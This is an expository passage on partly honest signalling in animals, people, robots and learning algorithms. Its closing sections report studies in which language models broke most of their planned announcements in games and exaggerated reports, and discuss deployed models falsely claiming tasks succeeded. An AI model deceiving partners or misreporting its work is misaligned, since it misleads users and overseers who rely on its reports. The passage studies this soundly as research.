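The pattern of errors is the easiest to check. In the earlier begging example, half the chicks are needy. All the needy chicks beg, and so do 25% of the healthy ones. If a biologist misjudges the hunger of one chick in ten, 7.5% of the chicks she calls needy will be silent and 32.5% of those she calls healthy will beg. If begging were fully honest, the same mistakes would make both figures 10%. A large imbalance between the two kinds of error therefore points towards deception.

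Biased errors can also produce this imbalance. Suppose that begging costs 0.30, which is enough to keep it honest, but chicks are unsure how hungry they are. A needy chick that begs gains 0.32 and a healthy one loses 0.08, so an uncertain chick does better to beg whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being needy. Many healthy chicks will then beg and few needy ones will stay silent, though no chick benefits from a false signal. A healthy chick that begs by mistake loses 0.08 on that occasion, while one that begs at a hybrid equilibrium breaks even. This difference would be extremely difficult to measure in a real nest, because the biologist would have to work out how both a meal and the effort of begging affect survival.

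Variation among receivers is more informative. If errors are rare enough for responding to be worthwhile, all receivers in the same circumstances should respond, as should all honest weak animals that meet a threat. At a hybrid equilibrium, by contrast, parents will differ in how they respond. A biologist would have to rule out other reasons for the difference, such as some parents having less food to give, and should test the same receivers repeatedly to see whether some are always trusting or each one varies. There seems to be little such evidence even for drongos. They also steal from one another with false alarms, and Flower told National Geographic (2014) that nobody knew whether some individuals were easier to fool than others.

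This test is weak when the cost of a signal is almost high enough to keep signalling honest. With begging at a cost of 0.20, parents respond 91% of the time even though a quarter of healthy chicks lie. A biologist who watched 30 requests for food would have about a 6% chance of seeing no refusals, and could easily dismiss one or two as accidents. At a cost of 0.11, parents refuse half of all requests, so a much smaller study would be enough.

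Raising the cost of a signal would distinguish the explanations more clearly, since a hybrid equilibrium with all-or-nothing responses should end up with more generous parents and no less lying. Parents and offspring would need time to adjust, so making begging harder for an afternoon would probably only reduce begging. Comparing populations in which the cost naturally differs may be more useful than an experiment, provided that the stakes for receivers are similar.

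Identifying a hybrid equilibrium requires measuring the lying rate, the variation among receivers and the receivers' average gain in the same population. None of the field studies described here measured all three. In 2025, Chisausky and colleagues were still discussing how biologists might detect such an equilibrium.

Cycles in inherited behaviour would be too slow to watch, but learned behaviour could cycle much faster. A babbler becomes less responsive to a repeated alarm within 40 minutes, and a drongo often changes its call after one failure, so both birds can adjust within a day. If these adjustments produce cycles, recordings of every alarm call in one territory over some weeks should show a call becoming common, losing its effect, falling out of use and then working again. The drongos' changes also suggest that their false alarms are not random mistakes by honest signallers, which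 would have no reason to change their calls after a failure.

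## Laboratory tests with birds and people

Field tests of these models are difficult partly because nobody knows what a meal or a burrow is worth to a wild animal. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and assigns each signaller its type. She can calculate the predicted lying rate beforehand and compare it with what her subjects do, and she can change the cost of a signal between sessions. The drawback is that her subjects learn over hours or weeks, whereas the models describe selection over generations.

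### Blue jays in a signalling game

In 2014, Polnaszek and Stephens, in *Why not lie*, reported on a signalling game they had taught to pairs of blue jays. Számadó and Penn describe the game in *Why does costly signalling evolve*. The two birds were in adjacent cages, and red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state on that trial was "true" or "false". The sender signalled by hopping onto one of two perches, and the receiver responded by choosing a perch on the same side or the opposite one. The receiver earned food only if its choice matched the state. In one treatment, the two birds' interests were the same. In the other, the sender did better whenever the receiver responded as if the state were true, whatever the lights showed. The researchers made signalling costly by requiring the sender to fly loops between perches first.

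The prediction comes from Hurd's small game. Let a "true" response be worth 1 to the sender when the state is true and D when it is false, and let the flights cost c. Signalling is honest if

1 > c > D

When the birds' interests coincide, D is negative because a sender that misleads its partner also loses food. Honesty then needs no signalling cost, and extra flights shouldn't affect it as long as c stays below 1. When their interests conflict, D is positive. If D were 0.6, for example, lying would still be profitable with flights that cost 0.2, but not with flights that cost 0.8.

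The jays' behaviour matched both predictions. Senders that shared the receiver's interests were consistently honest, however many flights signalling took. Senders with opposed interests often lied when signalling took few flights, and lied far less when it took many. Tiredness alone does not explain this drop, because senders with shared interests kept signalling when it took more flights.

Receivers followed signals more often when the signals were reliable. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens give the rule that a bird should follow a signal when doing so is correct more often than always picking the option that is most often correct. If one option is correct on 70% of trials, a signal that is correct on 65% does not help the bird, even though the signal is usually right.

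This experiment tested whether cost deters lying, not whether a mixture of true and false signals can last. Polnaszek and Stephens modelled only cases where the state is true at least half the time and the receiver gains as much from a correct response to a true state as from a correct response to a false one, which sets the belief threshold at one half. Even if every sender in a false state lied, at least half the signals would be true, so receivers would lose nothing by responding to all of them. Senders therefore don't risk losing their audience by lying, and the hybrid equilibrium of the begging game does not arise. When signalling costs little, the model predicts that senders always lie when the state is false.

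Számadó and Penn praise the experiment but deny that it supports the handicap principle. The receivers couldn't see the flights, so the flights could not have demonstrated anything to them. The researchers also made the flights equally costly to the sender in both states. If they had imposed the cost only on senders that signalled in a false state, signalling would have been just as honest and honest senders would have borne no cost. Számadó and Penn add that the jays' signal was artificial, and that teaching birds to respond to a cost does not show that selection would produce such a cost. They regard the study as a proof of concept.

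### Students with fixed costs

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, separated the cost of signalling honestly from the cost of lying. They recruited 196 students in Budapest, who played in groups of 12 to 20. In each round the computer made half the players signallers and half receivers, and made half the signallers high types and half low types. A signaller sent one of two meaningless signs, such as a pair of brackets, and a receiver then gave or refused a resource. A signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 Hungarian forints. A receiver earned the same for giving to a high type or refusing a low type. Each treatment lasted 20 rounds, and the players changed roles between rounds.

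In the first set of treatments, both signs cost a player the same. In the second, one sign cost everybody 1,500 forints more than the other. The resource was worth only 1,200, so nobody should have sent the costlier sign. In the third, that sign cost low types 1,500 more but high types only 200 more, so players should have been fully honest. Within each set, Számadó and colleagues also varied the total that high types paid for the costlier sign, setting it at 100 forints, zero, or minus 100 (a bonus).

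A signal counts as honest here if the costlier sign came from a high type or the cheaper one from a low type.

| Extra cost of the costlier sign | Honest signals, predicted | Honest signals, observed | Receivers correct, predicted | Receivers correct, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everybody | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low types, 200 for high types | 100% | 71% | 100% | 58% |

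The total amount that high types paid had no detectable effect on honesty. Signals were honest 60% of the time when high types paid for the costlier sign, 57% when it was free and 59% when they got a bonus for it. The extra cost of lying had a large effect, as the table shows, which supports the modern theory over Zahavi's. But even in the most favourable treatments, honesty fell well short of the prediction.

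Very little of that shortfall was deception. By the last rounds, over 90% of low types were sending the cheaper sign, but only about 65% of high types were sending the costlier one. At most 13% of the costlier signs were therefore false, and most of the misleading signals came from high types who sent the cheaper sign. This is because the payoffs gave low types a much stronger reason to be honest than high types. Receivers gave the resource to about 80% of players who sent the costlier sign and 36% of those who sent the cheaper one, so sending the costlier sign raised a signaller's expected earnings by about 530 forints. After its extra cost, a high type gained about 330 forints by sending it, whereas a low type lost about 970. High types had even less reason to send it early in a session, because they gain nothing from it until receivers are at least 17 percentage points more likely to respond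 to it than to the cheaper sign.

Receivers also used the signals less well than they could have. A receiver who gave to everyone sending the costlier sign and refused everyone else would have been right 71% of the time, but the students were right only 58% of the time. Honesty and accuracy were both still improving, so 20 rounds may have been too few to show where they would have settled. Számadó and colleagues also suggest that switching roles encouraged honesty, since a player who is sometimes a receiver benefits from a signalling system that works. However, switching also gave the players less practice in each role.

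To test the hybrid equilibrium, this design would need fewer high types and a smaller extra cost for low types, say 600 forints, so that lying can be profitable. With equal numbers of both types and equal stakes for receivers, the belief threshold is one half, so receivers could tolerate every low type lying, as in the jays' game. If only a third of signallers were high types, half the low types would be expected to lie and half the receivers to respond.

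### A test of partly honest communication

Hannah Rubin, Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and Simon Huttegger ran an experiment on the hybrid equilibrium. People played a signalling game in which the two sides' interests conflicted and the cost of signalling was too low to align them. Theory predicts that such players will reach a partly informative system. In a control condition their interests coincided, so full communication was possible. *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2015) reported that the subjects learned to communicate. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), concludes that partial communication can occur even when interests do not coincide.

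This is the closest laboratory evidence for the kind of equilibrium Zollman and colleagues proposed, and it counts against the view that cheap signals must be ignored when interests conflict. It is weaker evidence that people play the hybrid equilibrium, which also requires particular rates of lying and responding. The Budapest students also ended up with a partly informative signal in a treatment where theory predicted full honesty, so slow learning and mistakes can produce a similar pattern.

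Számadó and colleagues object that the control condition changed the players' interests and left open whether the cost of signals caused the partial honesty. A useful extra condition would keep the conflict and make the signals free. The hybrid equilibrium disappears when signals are free, so any communication that remained would need another explanation.

Averages over a session could also mislead if lying and trust circle the equilibrium as players learn, as they do in evolving populations.

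### More truth and more trust than theory predicts

People communicate even when signals are free and interests conflict. Economists have tested this with Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, in which the sender wants a somewhat larger response than the receiver wants to give. In theory, the sender can convey only a rough range, and senders do not get a larger response on average by wanting more. In the earlier example of chicks with two calls, the average portion is 0.5, which equals the average hunger.

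*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that in earlier experiments, people conveyed less information when their interests diverged more, as predicted. But senders consistently exaggerated and still conveyed more information than the equilibrium allows. One possible reason was that most experiments let people send only numbers, which might artificially encourage exaggeration. The paper's own experiment let people write messages in ordinary language, and both patterns persisted.

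Receivers do not fully correct for the exaggeration. Groseclose (2021) examined data from an experiment by the economists Cai and Wang. Rational receivers should discount the senders' bias so that their average decision is the same as it would have been with no messages. In every version of the experiment, the average decision instead shifted in the direction that senders preferred. On a scale from 0, where senders cannot fool receivers, to 1, Groseclose puts the effect at about 0.32. The equivalent in the chick example would be parents handing over more than 0.5 on average.

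De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, burn money to add credibility, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. These tended to break down only when interests diverged further, and high types then started burning money. Of the models de Haan and colleagues considered, the best fit to the data assumed that people bear a cost when they lie.

### What a dislike of lying does to a mixture

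A psychological cost of lying undermines the laboratory's main advantage, because the experimenter controls the money but not how people feel about lying for it. The modified Budapest game shows how much this could matter. A third of signallers are high types, the resource is worth 1,200 forints, and the costlier sign costs low types an extra 600 forints and high types an extra 200. The predictions below assume that, apart from this psychological cost, players maximise their earnings.

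| Players | Low types that lie | Receivers that respond to the costlier sign |
|---|---|---|
| Care only about money | 50% | 50% |
| All dislike lying as much as losing 300 forints | 50% | 75% |
| 30% never lie | 50% | 50% |
| 60% never lie | 40% | 100% |
| 70% believe every costlier sign | 100% | 70% |

If everybody mildly dislikes lying, the lying rate does not change and receivers respond more, just as when begging became costlier. An experimenter who looked only at the money would wrongly conclude that the receivers were too trusting, because they were responding correctly to signallers who dislike lying. If signallers disliked lying as much as losing 600 forints, nobody would lie.

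A minority of people who never lie does not change the average rate of lying. If 30% of low types always tell the truth, the others lie about 71% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at one half. Records of individual players would show the difference, since some would never lie and others would lie often. Once more than half of the players refuse to lie, the rest are too few to bring lying up to the highest rate that receivers tolerate. The result then resembles the state that Johnstone and Grafen described, with a limited class of liars and receivers who always respond.

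Excess trust has the opposite effect. Low types break even on lying when half the receivers respond, so if 70% believe everything, every low type lies and two thirds of the costlier signs are false. The trusting receivers then lose money, and some of them would probably learn from it over a long enough session.

A dislike of lying can even create a mixture that theory otherwise rules out. Suppose both signs cost the same for everyone, but low types dislike lying as much as losing 300 forints. The game then has a hybrid equilibrium in which half the low types lie and a quarter of receivers respond. Communication in a free-signal condition would therefore suggest a dislike of lying, though confusion or habit could also explain it.

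Such motives may have affected players in the second set of Budapest treatments. Nobody could profit from the costlier sign there, but high types sent it more often than low types did. Receivers were 28 percentage points more likely to give to players who sent it. That was worth about 330 forints, so a high type lost about 1,170 on average by sending it. Számadó and colleagues mention a general tendency to tell the truth and the switching of roles as possible explanations. Experiments in which people report a die roll for money show that some people are much more willing to lie than others. Giving the same players both a die-roll task and a signalling game would show whether those who lie about the die also send false signals. Moral objections to lying presumably don't affect blue jays, so their honesty is easier to interpret.

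## Partly honest signalling in robots, learning algorithms and language models

Artificial agents can play a signalling game for millions of rounds with payoffs that the experimenter sets, and the simplest of them have no aversion to lying. Researchers can also inspect their strategies directly, unlike those of a jay or a student. Experiments with these agents can test the theory's conditions for a stable mixture. Receivers must not lose on average by believing the signals, and the benefit of lying must fall as lying becomes more common. After a disturbance, the lying rate should return to its old level or at least cycle around it.

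### Robots that hid their food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light that other robots could see, and doing so did not lower its score.

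Each robot's behaviour depended on 33 artificial genes. The population was 100 groups of ten robots, and the best-scoring fifth supplied the genes for the next generation, with mutation and recombination. Mitri and colleagues ran 500 generations in 20 separate lines.

In one experiment, the robots had to flash blue light at random half the time. Robots that found the food stayed beside it, so blue light became concentrated there and other robots evolved to approach it. The light was a cue, since no robot had evolved to inform others. In the next experiment, the flashing could evolve too. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, and they pushed one another away, so a robot did better if its light attracted nobody. The experiment used an index from 0 to 1 to measure how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell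 as robots stopped flashing near the food.

But it never fell to zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light for the rest of the experiment. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, so a robot that flashes beside the food attracts strong competition. As the light becomes less informative, robots follow it less, and flashing does less harm to the robot that flashes. The advantage of concealment therefore shrinks as concealment spreads, and eventually selection is too weak to remove the flashing robots that mutation keeps producing. The direct evidence for this is modest. Selection against flashing near food was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

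They also cut the mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold for the last 250 generations. Robots then flashed near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation accounts for some of the flashing. The information in the light and the attraction to it did not detectably change, because the robots also foraged better and more of them gathered at the food. Because the rates stayed low, this test does not show whether a population pushed away from its balance would return to it.

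In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, 11.2% did so more than half the time, and about a third avoided blue light. Weak selection and steady mutation are enough to produce this variation, so it need not be a polymorphism in which each kind does equally well. The same caution applies to song sparrows that consistently threaten too much or too little.

The robots here mainly evolved not to signal, which Searcy and Nowicki do not generally count as deception. They did become more likely to flash near poison than near food, which could mislead a robot that followed the light. Attraction to the light persisted under selection, so following it still seems to have helped slightly, apparently because so many robots were at the food that even rare flashes marked it.

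### Learners in the begging game

In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick had 100 simulated individuals learn the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child may beg and a parent may feed it. The individuals used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation. Each individual moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new payoff. It chose the action with the highest estimate, except 1% of the time, when it acted at random. Each individual played about 10,000 games as the child and 10,000 as the parent.

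In the main example, half the children are needy. An unfed needy child dies, an unfed healthy child survives with probability 0.8, and a fed child survives unless begging has harmed it. Begging cuts the child's chance of survival by a tenth, and feeding the child cuts the parent's from 1 to 0.8. The relatedness between parent and child is 0.25. Begging does too little harm to keep signalling fully honest, and the learners became partly honest. Needy children almost always begged, and healthy ones begged about half the time. Parents fed about 90% of the children that begged and none that stayed silent.

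With these payoffs, the hybrid equilibrium has 16% of healthy children begging and 62% of parents responding. The learners lied and trusted far more often. A parent that feeds a begging child earns 1.025, counting its own survival and a quarter of the child's. If it refuses, it earns 1.00 when the child is needy and 1.18 when it is healthy. With a third of the begging false, refusing earns 1.06 on average, so these parents would have done better not to feed begging children.

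The learning rule probably explains why the parents kept feeding. If a parent happens to refuse several needy children in a row, its estimate of the value of refusing falls below 1.025 and it switches to feeding. After that it refuses only when it acts at random, about once in 200 requests, so it rarely corrects the estimate, which is too low. Natural selection does not have this problem, because parents that refuse leave more offspring whether or not other parents ever try refusing.

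The lying rate did change with the parents' payoffs as theory predicts. As relatedness fell from about 0.3 to 0.2, healthy children begged less, because a parent that gains less by feeding a needy child tolerates fewer false requests. Once relatedness was too low for parents to gain even by feeding a needy child, all begging stopped.

Full honesty was rare even where it was an ESS. Over most of that range, the learners settled on a state in which no child begs and parents feed every child, as in Hamblin and Hurd's genetic algorithm. Honest begging emerged reliably only where every other equilibrium left the child or the parent worse off. Catteeuw and Manderick did not disturb their populations, and their published rates are averages over 100 simulations, which would hide any cycles.

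### Learners in the cheap-talk game

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let two Q-learners play Crawford and Sobel's game for up to ten million rounds. The game had six possible states, from 0 to 1, with six messages and eleven responses. Both learners experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of conflict, meaning the amount by which the sender's preferred response exceeds the receiver's.

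Nearly all the pairs ended at or very near an equilibrium, and most were partly honest in that each message covered a range of states. The ranges widened as interests diverged. Full honesty appeared only where the conflict was close to zero, although it remains an equilibrium up to a conflict of 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. Above 0.3, where no informative equilibrium exists, messages conveyed nothing. As with the chicks' soft and loud calls, there is no lying rate.

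Receivers generally did better than they would have by ignoring the messages. The exception was a version in which low states were more common than high ones, where receivers did worse and senders earned more. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) reached a different result in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. Their sender never quite stops experimenting, and their receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as possible. They proved that when the two sides' interests conflict by more than a small amount, this learning process does not settle at any of the game's equilibria. In their simulations, with 21 states, the sender lumped the highest states together and kept changing its messages for the rest.

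The changes follow a pattern that they call an escalator. Suppose the sender wants a response 0.1 higher than the receiver does, and the state is 0.3. The sender learns to use the message that currently means 0.4. The receiver then lowers its response to that message, and the sender moves on to a higher one. Eventually the sender uses the lowest message almost only in random experiments, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and responds with 0.5. The sender then adopts it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

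Exaggeration loses its value here as it spreads, and the receiver always gains by listening. On average, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the ordinary game. The language never settles, much like the closed orbits around a hybrid equilibrium, except that the meanings of the messages also rotate. The two studies differ both in how long the sender experiments and in how quickly the receiver adapts, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender would learn less from the messages.

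### Language models as advisers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, start a game with habits learned from human text and human approval. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight of them play the sender in the cheap-talk game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message, for a total of 39,569 messages. The table shows how much information the messages conveyed, with 100% meaning that they fully revealed the number. It omits one model that often broke the required format.

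| Extra amount the sender wants | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 53% |
| 0.04 | 91% | 33% |
| 0.08 | 85% | 22% |
| 0.12 | 82% | 18% |

The models revealed far more information than theory allows, but they also exaggerated. They typically reported the true number plus the extra amount they wanted, so a model that saw 0.50 and wanted 0.12 more reported 0.62. Almost every such report was false if taken literally, but anyone who knew the habit could recover the true number by subtracting the extra amount. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

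The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to past messages and true numbers, so the experiment did not measure belief. The payoffs do show how much believing the messages would reduce a receiver's losses. Each side loses the square of the distance between the response and its preferred response. At a conflict of 0.12, a receiver that ignored the messages would lose 0.083 on average, and one that took every report at face value would lose at most 0.014. A receiver loses 0.035 even in the most informative equilibrium, so a gullible receiver of these exaggerated reports does better than a sophisticated one at equilibrium.

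If receivers learned to subtract 0.12, a sender interested only in its payoff would start adding 0.24. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test whether the models would escalate in this way, because each message was a single exchange. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, four models designed to reason at length named a correct range in between 20% and 99% of their messages, and the other four models almost never did. Using the ranges usually left the sender worse off, because the procedure already corrected for exaggeration. The models' frankness is therefore weak evidence that they would pass up a profitable deception.

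### Broken promises among language models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied promises, where the hidden fact is what a player will do next. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. Announcements were free and not binding. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and they were instructed to maximise their outcome.

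In groups where every player was the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill, and 15.3% in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort any player makes. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the private plan described the deviation in more than 90% of cases, so most of these deviations were planned. But the models had to give a planned action and a public announcement separately, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

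After each round, every agent also scored its trust in the others from 1 to 5:

| Model and game | Broken announcements at first | Later | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% | Stays between 1.0 and 1.2 |
| Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 12–28% | Rises from 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Claude, contributions to a shared pool | 97–100% | 8% | Rises from 1.0 to 4.2 |

Trust was low where lying was common and rose as lying declined, but this doesn't show that either caused the other. To find out, an experimenter would have to fix one, for instance by adding players programmed to believe everything, and measure the other. Lying also didn't always decline. In a game that needs one volunteer to make a sacrifice for everybody, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and between 33% and 38% by the fifth.

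A broken announcement need not be deceptive. In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by promising to order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which raised everyone's payoff. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) therefore counts a misstated action as deception only if the sender stands to gain by it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion to the study by Shi and colleagues, sorts lies by who benefits and divides the number of each kind by the number of situations that offered an opportunity for it, which comes close to a lying rate as biologists would define it. But the paper tests one model at a time against announcements that the experimenters supply, so no receiver can stop believing the model.

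In mixed groups, an agent that believed the others' promises earned less than they did. When one Llama agent dined with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama ordered the cheap meal when the others promised to, but they then ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it spoke last and had heard every promise. The gap lasted all ten rounds, so Llama kept believing the promises even though it lost by doing so. Natural selection would make such receivers rarer, but here the same model played every round.

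The diner's dilemma is also an odd test of belief. A selfish diner does better ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, so in a single round even a true promise gives it no reason to change its order, and no share of true promises would meet the belief threshold. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both ordered the expensive meal every time. At first, about 90% of their announcements were false promises to order the cheap one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal truthfully and trust had risen to about 4, though their payoffs were the same as when they lied.

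Two further studies bear on whether language models respond to signals and whether the rewards for lying affect how they lie. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested whether agents' choices depended on numerical messages from other agents. In repeated games, they did in up to 29 of 69 tests, while random numbers presented in the same way had no effect. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents sharing a resource declared their intentions to one another. Agents deceived each other more when explicitly permitted to lie. Disclosing a record of past actions made lies less effective and changed the kinds of lies agents told, but not the number.

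### False reports by models in use

Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception by deployed systems. A rate for a model in everyday use would have to come from checking its real reports, such as its claims to have completed a task, against the work itself. The meaning of that rate would depend on whether the evaluator divided the number of false reports by the model's failures or by its claims of success. Suppose a model fails at 10 of 100 tasks and reports two of the failures as successes. It lies about 20% of its failures, but only 2 of its 92 claims of success, or about 2%, are false. If an improved version fails at 5 tasks and misreports one of them, the share of false claims falls to about 1%, while the lying rate stays at 20%. A falling share of false claims can therefore mean that a model has become more capable without becoming more honest.

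Neither figure would show that the mixture is stable. Stability also depends on how often users act on the reports, how much a mistaken belief harms them, and whether they become more suspicious when false reports increase. None of the experiments with language models measured these things among users or pushed the lying rate away from its usual level to see whether it came back. A simple test of this kind would add a few scripted liars to a group for some rounds, remove them, and record lying and trust until both stopped changing.
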